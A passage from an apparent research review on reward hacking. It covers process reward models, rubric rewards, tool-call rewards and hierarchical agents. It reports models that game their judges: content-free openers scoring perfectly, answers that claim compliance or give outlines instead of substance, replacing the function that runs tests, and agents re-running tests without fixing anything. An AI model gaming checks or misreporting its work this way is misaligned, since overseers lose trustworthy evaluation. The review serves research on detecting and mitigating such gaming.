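In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen families in three progressively harsher ways. The Skywork models predict whether a solution will succeed, and the solution's score is the prediction at the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, and the solution's score is the lowest score given to any step.

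The mildest test was to edit existing solutions and see how the scores changed. A good judge should ignore changes of wording and lower its score sharply when an edit makes the reasoning wrong. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average changes for the 7-billion-parameter model of each family.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
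| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both judges correctly ignored wording almost completely, but they were much less reliable at judging logic. Skywork barely penalized unfounded assumptions, while Qwen penalized many of them heavily but missed others. The most worrying result is that solutions kept much of their score when paired with an unrelated question. A judge might reasonably infer a missing question from the solution, but a mismatched one should be easy to detect. The paper is inconsistent about which judge handled this better. Its text says that Skywork penalized the mismatch and Qwen mostly didn't, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

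In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used the judges' gradients to search for strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They developed the strings on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest, and tested them on eight solutions from the 2025 contest. A 100-token string raised the smallest Skywork model's average score on the 2025 problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Such strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

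Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum step score protected Qwen, because raising one step's score pushed others down. Another possibility is that the search failed to find an effective string. Even on the eight solutions used for the search, the best string left Qwen's score at 0.437, well below the 0.658 it gave with no string. The attacks also placed the strings after the solution for Skywork, where they could directly affect the last score, but before the solution for Qwen.

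In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM as the only source of reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model trained with Qwen replied to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is very high. Qwen had resisted the optimized strings, but ordinary training quickly produced a reply that exploited it.

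To find out what the Skywork-trained model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. Before training, solutions scored 0.246 on average. After training they scored 0.641, and after rewording, 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

They attribute this share to style. Rewording had hardly affected ordinary solutions in the first test, so training seems to have produced a style that the judge overrated and that ordinary solutions rarely used. However, the first test used a larger Skywork model, and the smaller one may always have been more sensitive to wording. The other 57% survived rewording, but accuracy stayed near zero, so much of it probably reflects elaborate but wrong mathematics rather than better reasoning.

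These results show that a PRM can fail completely, but they exaggerate how badly it would do in more favourable conditions. The language model was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and gaming was nearly the only way to raise the score. Cheng and colleagues used problems that their models could often solve, and saw large real gains before the gaming began.

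### Better judges and conditional rewards

One remedy is to train the PRM on harder mistakes. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two language models against each other, a generator and a PRM. The generator turns correct steps into wrong ones and earns a point when the PRM accepts the result. The PRM earns a point for each correct verdict and loses one for each incorrect one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors. In one dice problem, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one.

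Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM to train a language model with 12 billion parameters. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 76.8% to 86.8%. Accuracy reached 80.0% with training on final answers and 83.0% with a PRM trained without an adversary. The new PRM's lead over final-answer training was larger on JEEBench, a test based on a hard Indian entrance exam, where accuracy was 58.6% with the new PRM and 48.2% with final-answer training.

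This is good evidence that step rewards can beat final-answer rewards when the step judge is strong enough. It is weaker evidence about hacking, since the main experiments don't compare the PRM's score with accuracy as training continues. The adversary also learns from an imperfect program that decides whether a step is wrong partly by its similarity to a reference solution. The PRM still accepted some wrong steps that look sound unless one checks whether the problem permits them, such as a convergence test applied to a series that didn't meet its conditions and an inequality used outside the range where it holds.

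Another remedy is to keep the flawed judge but limit its influence. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, combined step scores with a final-answer check in a method called PROGRS. The model writes several solutions to each problem. For wrong solutions, training subtracts the average step score of all the wrong ones in the group:

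S̃ = S if the answer is correct, and S − μ_wrong if it is not

The method then adds a weighted S̃ to the ordinary advantage from the final answer. In one case, the model had to find the largest value of an algebraic expression. It assumed all four variables were equal and got 3/4, but the correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The argument was fluent and consistent, and its steps scored 0.736. The other wrong solutions were nearly as fluent, with an overall average of 0.643, so subtracting that average left a bonus of 0.093.

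Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight solutions per problem. Training on final answers alone gave 68.4% on MATH-500. Adding step scores without the subtraction gave 67.8%, and adding them with it gave 74.9%. The step scores therefore helped only when correct answers had priority, and were otherwise useless or slightly harmful. The researchers describe the subtraction as a way to reduce noise, but it probably also acts as an extra penalty for being wrong, because it lowers the reward of every wrong solution and no correct one.

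The protection is incomplete because when every solution in a group is wrong, the final-answer check can't distinguish them, and the step scores alone determine which are reinforced. The fluent solution that gave 3/4 would still get a small bonus. Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. On MATH-500, PROGRS scored 81.5%, against 77.3% for the stronger run trained on final answers, but on the AMC contest problems it scored 57.0% against that run's 66.0%.

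Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) found no useful step reward in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, which used artificial algebra and logic problems, half of which had no answer. They divided the reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and tried rewards based on language-model judges, programs that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards helped any of their three models on either kind of problem. A reward that seemed plausible for algebra also differed greatly from one that would suit logic. They give no figures for these attempts, so it isn't clear whether the models gamed the rewards or just failed to learn from them.

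Rewarding final answers failed on the algebra problems as well. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct for half of the problems. This wasn't gaming as defined here, because the check was accurate, but the models were stuck at 50% accuracy. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts raised accuracy to 61%, 66% and 99% for the three models. This fits the result of Uesato and colleagues, whose system reasoned much better after imitating worked solutions. A model can learn good steps from such examples without being given a step score to exploit.

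### Small steps or missing context

In most of these experiments, the judge of whole solutions was a program with the correct answer, while the step judge was a neural network that estimated correctness. The program's advantage may come from having the correct answer, so the hacking of step judges is not enough to show that judges should look at whole solutions. When Uesato and colleagues used learned judges at both levels, they found no clear difference.

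A learned judge of complete answers can also make nearly the same mistake as a PRM. The judge that Zhao and colleagues used had a reference answer but still accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step", almost the same sentence that Qwen's PRM gave a perfect score. The sentence is fine as a step and fails only as a solution, so the PRM's score for the step was defensible. The fault lay in using that score to reward the whole answer.

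In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues distinguish labels that record whether a step is correct from labels that record how much it is likely to contribute to a correct final answer. Rewarding only correctness encourages empty steps, because they can't be wrong. Rewarding contribution should prevent this, since an empty step doesn't advance the solution. But Skywork's PRM judges contribution, and training still raised its predictions of success for solutions that were nearly all wrong. Judging contribution removes one way of gaming the judge, but the judge must still be able to tell whether a step contributes.

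The evidence therefore suggests that resistance to gaming depends more on what information the judge has about the steps than on their size. PRMs did worst when they supplied the whole reward, and much better when a check on the final answer limited how much reward their mistakes could produce. However, that check can leave bad reasoning uncorrected when the answer happens to be right, which matters if people will read or rely on the reasoning. It also requires a known answer, which a research plan or a report outline doesn't have.

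## Itemised scores against overall scores

Like research plans, medical advice has no known final answer to check. Training for such tasks often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for each question that a language model marks as met or unmet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual case for rubrics, which is that they make it easier to see why a response scored well and to control what training rewards. The survey also warns that models may write long responses with little substance, or repeat a rubric's keywords without meeting its criteria, and experiments from 2026 found both problems.

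Like step scores, rubrics change only the level at which a response is judged, so the model can still change both the structure and the wording of its response.

### What a rubric pays for

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response satisfies:

R = (Σ_{w>0} w·g + Σ_{w<0} |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

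Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a response earns their weight by avoiding them.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine are each met by stating a particular fact, and the tenth is met by making no false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and no errors scores (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. If the model adds several paragraphs containing three more of the facts and two false claims, the score rises to 7/10 = 0.7. Further false claims don't lower the score, because the response has already lost the only point for accuracy. Padding doesn't lower it either, since no criterion covers it.

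These proportions are realistic. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.

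### Grader errors and missing criteria

A model can raise its rubric score without improving because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, running the training in each field once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same responses against the same rubrics but had no part in training. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

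Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members considered unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, didn't prevent the rise in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, where the share still increased by about 25 percentage points.

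The judges' mistakes were mostly small. In 36% of cases the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a multi-part criterion, in 35% it credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

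Training with the weaker judge still produced some real improvement. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. A better judge therefore prevented much of the gaming that came from marking errors.

It did not fix the gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model, using the same three panel models with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the rubric favoured the trained model while the judgement without a rubric favoured the original. The ratings without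 the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's responses averaged 5,778 characters, against 2,086. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims. The model seems to have become less accurate mainly by saying more, as in the ten-criterion example.

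This is good evidence that a rubric can reward responses that look worse as a whole, but the 78.4% probably overstates the problem. When judging without a rubric, the judges were told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and two of the five qualities they rated before giving an overall score were conciseness and relevance. A patient might reasonably prefer the more complete answer. The judges were also language models, and each configuration had only one training run. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain as a matter of preference.

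Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between presence and absence criteria explains the result, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They found that overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, and describe this smaller fall as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality didn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall. A proper test would train one model on the existing rubrics and another on rubrics that give more weight to errors and padding.

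The study also did not train a model on a single overall score for comparison, so its findings show how itemised rewards fail, but not that they fail more than overall ones. *Writing-Zero* showed in its creative-writing experiment that overall scores can encourage length too.

### Changing the criteria at every step

If a model finds an easy trick for satisfying a criterion such as "well organised", a fixed rubric rewards that trick on every question with a similar criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Rubric Dropout* by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. They scored all responses to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison between them stayed fair.

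They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a held-out judge on questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the held-out judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the held-out judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

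| Model size (parameters) | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% dropped | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains, of 2 to 7 points, are fairly convincing because they appear at every model size. The medical gains may be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. The run in the table averaged 26.2, but the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the model trained without dropout. Almost every other result comes from a single run.

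Dropout also slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, so stopping training there would have left it about ten points better than the late dropout runs. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising and a stronger judge is expensive to run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a less expensive signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. This drop shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score.

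Dropping too many criteria does harm. With 60% of them gone, the largest medical model scored 27.7, half a point below the model trained without dropout. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which responses differed most gave a slightly lower score, 27.0. Yang and colleagues suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to game, though a difference this small could also be chance.

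Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One of Yang and colleagues' rubrics is for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and several of its 16 criteria repeat the same age ranges. If a rubric states a requirement r times and training drops each criterion with probability f, all the copies are dropped together with probability only fʳ, which is about 6% for four copies and a dropout rate of one half. They therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which raised the held-out score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 figure uses the weaker of the two medical runs described above, and in the other pair of runs, dropping criteria individually did better.

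None of this adds criteria missing from the rubric. Randomly dropping criteria changes which ones count at a given step, but over many steps the same list still determines the reward. The held-out judge in these experiments also used a rubric, so its scores can't show whether dropout reduced faults that no criterion covered.

### Credit for claiming to comply

A judge that works through a list of criteria may look for a sentence to match each one, and a model can supply the sentence without the substance. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this on science questions. The baseline model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. It then trained on rubric rewards from another language model, Qwen3-32B.

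One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The baseline's response included statements that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, although the excerpt that Wang and colleagues print contains no derivation. A response from their own method contained actual formulas but scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues measured how common this was by searching for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance, and found them in 75.2% of the baseline's responses after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The same judge then regraded those responses under instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and a further check of the quotations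 lowered the score by only 0.018, so the judge could evidently have noticed the missing content the first time.

The problem persisted in a separate run that left the instruction to maximise the score out of the imitation stage. The model learned to write outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that the answer should discuss performance and "provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. Regrading the suspected outlines lowered that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

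These models gamed a fine-grained judge by describing an answer instead of giving one, which is a very coarse change. Some of the step judges similarly gave high scores to a promise to solve the problem.

Regrading is a convincing way to detect this kind of gaming, but Wang and colleagues did not use it as a training reward. A model trained against the stricter judge might learn to supply quotable sentences that are wrong. They prevented most of the problem by changing the first stage of training, so that their model wrote its own responses and was trained on the next-token probabilities of the larger model, which was given the rubric. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of its responses contained the suspicious phrases, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. They suggest that the baseline had picked up claims of compliance from the answers it imitated and that the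 rubric reward then reinforced them. However, the baseline doesn't always learn to game the rubric. In their main comparison, where a different judge required evidence for every response, the seven-billion-parameter baseline scored 0.815 on science questions, close to the 0.829 of their own method.

### When separate scores help

Itemised rewards have a clearer advantage when a program can check each item. In *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), language models learned to call software tools by choosing the right tool, naming its parameters and filling in their values. The training data included the correct calls. *ToolRL* compared four rewards, ranging from partial credit for each of these items to credit only for a completely correct set of calls. The figures are accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

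| How the reward treats a call | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for tools, parameter names and values | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Separate credit, but the tools and parameter names must match exactly | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Names and values of a call's parameters must all match together | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| All or nothing | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

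The most detailed reward worked best for all three models, though only by a small margin for the middle one. With an all-or-nothing reward, an almost correct call scores the same as a completely wrong one, so a weak model gets little guidance.

The reward for choosing tools also discourages adding unnecessary ones. It equals the number of tools in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number in either. If the correct answer uses two tools and the model calls those two plus two others, it scores 2/4. A typical rubric would give it full marks for including both correct tools. The benefit of itemising therefore depends on which items the reward includes. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2% for the smallest model, a Qwen. The other Qwen model also got worse, while the Llama model improved by about one point.

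The ToolRL experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether partial credit leads to more gaming. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let a model replace the function that ran the tests with its own. One reward gave 3 points only for passing every test, and the other gave 3 points times the fraction of tests passed. Hacking began slightly later with credit per test, but the delay wasn't significant, and the final difference in hacking was negligible.

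This result is unsurprising for that loophole. A model that replaces the whole test function gets full marks under either reward, so dividing the marks barely changes what it gains by cheating. Credit per test might matter more if individual tests were faulty, because a model could then earn marks from one bad test without solving the problem.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) proposes a compromise for tests that may have such faults. A program scores 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and a tenth of the fraction passed otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten therefore scores 0.09, which is more than a worse attempt but far less than a complete solution.

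Separate scores are most useful when complete success is rare, because they distinguish near misses from worse failures. But each added item gives the judge another chance to be wrong, and training can exploit those mistakes one by one, just as small errors accumulated over 400 details in the earlier theoretical example. The benefit justifies this risk for tool calls, where a program can check the answer and unnecessary calls lower the score, more than it does for open-ended answers that a weak model judges against a list of things to include. For open-ended answers, a sensible design might keep the items but cap the points they add unless the response also does well on an overall score that penalises errors and padding.

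## Agents that choose subgoals: experiments on the scale of actions

A designer can change the size of the choices an agent makes while keeping the judge fixed, whereas step scores and rubrics change what the judge evaluates. Several experiments of this kind favour larger choices, but most measured task performance, and the few that examined gaming did not rule out other explanations.

### Coarser actions under a flawed reward

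Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment on the scale of actions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated settings with nine flawed proxy rewards, and compared each with a true reward that the agent never saw. In the traffic setting, the agent controls some of the cars on a road and chooses their accelerations. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a larger ε makes the actions coarser. If ε is 0.5, for example, an agent that chooses 0.8 gets 1.0.

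With the size of the agent's network held fixed, finer actions lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant. This is close to the comparison needed to test the claim, because the coarse and fine agents scored about the same on the flawed proxy.

However, this is one plot from one simulator, and rounding may have helped for a simpler reason. The true reward in the traffic setting penalizes acceleration as well as long commutes. Rounding turns every acceleration smaller than ε/2 into zero, which could make the cars drive more smoothly whatever the agent had learned. Rounding also reduces the number of available policies without turning acceleration into a structural decision, since the agent still acts just as often.

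The same paper also shows that an agent with very coarse actions can still game its reward. In a simulated epidemic, the agent's only choice each day was to raise, lower or keep the level of social-distancing rules. One proxy reward counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Agents with larger networks learned to impose strict rules before there were clear signs of infection, and the true reward dropped sharply.

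The best-known exploit from the traffic setting is also coarse. When the proxy was average speed instead of commute time, small networks merged their cars onto the highway, while large ones stopped them on the ramp so that traffic on the highway never slowed down. An agent that could choose only between "merge" and "wait" could find this exploit at least as easily.

### Why distant subgoals are easier to rank

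*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives a more specific reason to expect larger choices to be less affected by a judge's errors. It presents a method for training an agent to reach goals using only recorded data. The agent learns an estimate V(s, g) of how good it is to be in state s when the goal is g. An ordinary "flat" agent favours actions that lead to states with high estimates. HIQL uses the same estimates at two levels. An upper policy picks a subgoal about k steps ahead, and a lower policy picks the action that best approaches that subgoal.

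The flat agent struggles when the goal is far away. One wrong step costs very little, because the agent can turn round, so the true values of neighbouring states are nearly equal. But the errors in the estimates tend to grow with distance. Park and colleagues show the effect with an agent on a line, T steps from its goal, that can move one step left or right. The estimated value of a state at distance d from the goal is

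V̂ = −d·(1 + σz)

where z is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution for each state and goal, and σ sets the size of the errors. The flat agent compares a state at distance T − 1 with one at distance T + 1. Their true values differ by 2, and the error in the comparison has standard deviation σ√(2T² + 2). The chance of choosing the wrong direction is therefore

Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) )

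where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The upper policy compares subgoals k steps ahead and k steps behind. Their true values differ by 2k, so its chance of error is

Φ( −√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)) )

The lower policy's problem is the same as the flat agent's, with k in place of T. The chance that the final action is wrong is at most the sum of the two policies' error rates.

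Suppose the goal is 100 steps away and σ is 0.1. The flat agent goes the wrong way 44% of the time, barely better than chance. With subgoals 10 steps away, each policy errs about 8% of the time, so the combined error rate is at most 16%. With subgoals 2 or 50 steps away, that bound rises to 39%. Subgoals that are too close are as hard to rank as single actions, while distant ones leave the lower policy with nearly the original problem. In the signal-and-error model, a well-chosen subgoal distance raises the ratio of real differences to errors at both levels.

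Park and colleagues tested HIQL on simulated robots, including a four-legged one that has to cross a maze. The flat agent in the table learns its value estimates the same way HIQL does. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Flat agent | Subgoals one step ahead | Distant subgoals, full description | Distant subgoals, compact description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 63.5 | 74.8 | 89.9 | 86.8 |
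| Large maze | 50.7 | 49.0 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| Largest maze | 21.6 | 29.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |
| Kitchen tasks | 51.3 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 67.7 |

In the large maze, adding a second level didn't help when the subgoals were only one step ahead, but distant subgoals raised the score by more than 35 points, which is good evidence that the scale of the choice matters. But in the kitchen, distant subgoals did worse than no subgoals unless the upper policy could describe them in a compact, learned form, so an agent can lose the benefit of a larger choice if the choice is hard to express.

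In a separate set of mazes, Park and colleagues checked how often each agent chose the right action. For distant goals in mazes neither agent had seen before, HIQL was right 59.9% of the time and the flat agent 47.5%.

### When the agent looks for the errors

HIQL's argument concerns random estimation errors. It doesn't show that subgoals resist an optimizer that seeks out errors, as happens in reward hacking.

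In the line example, the upper policy compares only two subgoals. Suppose it could choose from 1,000 places that are all 100 steps from the goal, plus one that is only 90 steps away. If σ is still 0.1, the one of the 1,000 that looks closest will seem about 68 steps away, and the agent will pick the better place only about 1% of the time. Each choice is as large as before, but the agent has many more chances to overestimate a subgoal's value.

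HIQL mostly avoids this by limiting its search for subgoals. Its upper policy learns to imitate subgoals that occurred k steps later in the recorded data, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. Training therefore does little to push it toward subgoals unlike anything in the data, where the estimate could be badly wrong. An agent that searched freely for the highest-valued subgoal would lose this protection.

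Some errors are systematic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overestimate values when the environment is unpredictable, because it treats good luck as something the agent can control. If a robot once slid across a gap by accident, the method may overvalue the far side as a subgoal. Spacing the subgoals further apart doesn't correct this.

The line example also assumes that errors for different states are independent. A neural network's errors are often similar for neighbouring states, so they largely cancel when a flat agent compares those states. Errors at distant subgoals would cancel less, so the example probably exaggerates the advantage of subgoals, but the maze results suggest that much of the advantage remains in practice.

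### Replacing tokens with a smaller set of actions

Each token a language model writes is normally one action, chosen from more than 100,000 options. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced this number in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*. They added a network that reads each token with the text before it and assigns the token one of a small set of codes, called latent actions. The language model learns to write that token from the preceding text and the code. A separate policy learns to choose the code without seeing the token. Reinforcement learning then trains only this policy, while the part that writes the text stays frozen.

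Jia and colleagues tested whether training with latent actions instead of tokens reduces reward hacking. They used imperfect reward models to train models on preferences for four kinds of writing: academic, business, entertainment and literary. They trained each model once with the usual KL penalty and once without it, and had GPT-4 compare the results. With latent actions, GPT-4 preferred the version without the penalty 52.7% of the time on average, so removing the penalty did no visible harm. With ordinary token-level training, it preferred that version only 3.5% of the time.

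The token-level model had learned to avoid answering, so training on individual tokens had changed the coarse decision of whether to answer at all. When asked for the longest river in Africa, it said it would like to clarify what the user meant, whereas the model trained with latent actions named the Nile.

The difference is large and appeared for all four preferences. But the latent actions are not larger units like a plan or an outline, because the policy still chooses one for every token. They also reduce the opportunities for error less than one might expect. In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that converse about images, replacing a choice among about 152,000 tokens with one among 128 latent actions. Responses averaged about 200 tokens, which still allows up to 128^200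 sequences of actions. For a response of that length, the bound on the largest of N normal errors falls only from about 69σ to 44σ.

The frozen text generator is a more likely explanation for the resistance to hacking. The policy can steer the generator but can't change how it turns a code into words, which probably keeps the output closer to ordinary writing. If so, training with latent actions may resist gaming mainly because it changes the model less. A result near 50% would also be expected if removing the penalty had little effect on the policy. The comparison can't rule this out because it matches the KL settings but not the increases in the reward model's score.

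Latent actions also seem to bring real improvements. With the penalty in place, GPT-4 picked the latent-action model over the token-trained one 64% of the time. Li and colleagues report that their version scored 4% higher on average than a model trained at the token level. A language model gave those scores, though, so they are weak evidence about gaming.

### Extra credit for planning phrases

Another approach keeps tokens as the actions but gives some of them more influence on training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this with HICRA in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. To find phrases that guide a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", they group short phrases with similar meanings and keep the groups that appear in the most solutions. They count tokens in these phrases as planning tokens and all others as execution tokens.

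If A is the ordinary advantage, a planning token gets

A + 0.2·|A|

and an execution token gets A. A planning token in a successful answer therefore gets 20% more credit than the other tokens, and one in a failed answer gets 20% less blame.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared HICRA with ordinary GRPO. The table shows accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Minerva |
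|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 68.5 | 96.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HICRA | 73.1 | 97.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 24.9 | 83.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | HICRA | 31.0 | 89.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 8.9 | 53.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HICRA | 8.3 | 54.8 | 25.8 |

The gains are fairly consistent for the Qwen models and mixed for Llama. They suggest that rewarding planning is useful, at least once a model can carry out its plans. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that many models first became more reliable at calculation and formatting, and that later gains came with more varied planning. GPT-4o sorted failed attempts by cause, and errors of planning and strategy fell more during training than other errors.

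These experiments measured accuracy, not gaming, and HICRA's formula could encourage gaming under a weaker judge. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ordinary advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but HICRA gives a planning phrase +0.6 in a correct answer and −0.4 in a wrong one. If the phrase appears equally often in both, its average advantage is +0.1, so training makes it more common even though it has no effect on success. A reliable check of the final answer limits this effect. If a judge overrated answers that sound like planning, the bonus would add to the judge's error. Summed step scores led to a similar problem in the PURE experiments.

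### Stage rewards and empty commands

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found that agents also game rewards for completing the stages of a plan. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, they train agents to fix software and use a computer's command line. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan, with stages such as reproducing a bug, repairing it and checking the repair. It then carries out the plan, and its actions can earn rewards at three levels:

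- The outcome reward is 1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and −1 if it doesn't.
- The stage reward is 1 if a stage achieves what the plan required of it and −1 if it doesn't. Programs check some of the requirements, and a language model judges those that need interpretation.
- The command-level reward is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 for any other step.

The last of these exists because agents could cheat on the stage reward. A stage might require repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result. An agent could run the same test command several times without fixing anything, and the language model could misclassify this as real effort.

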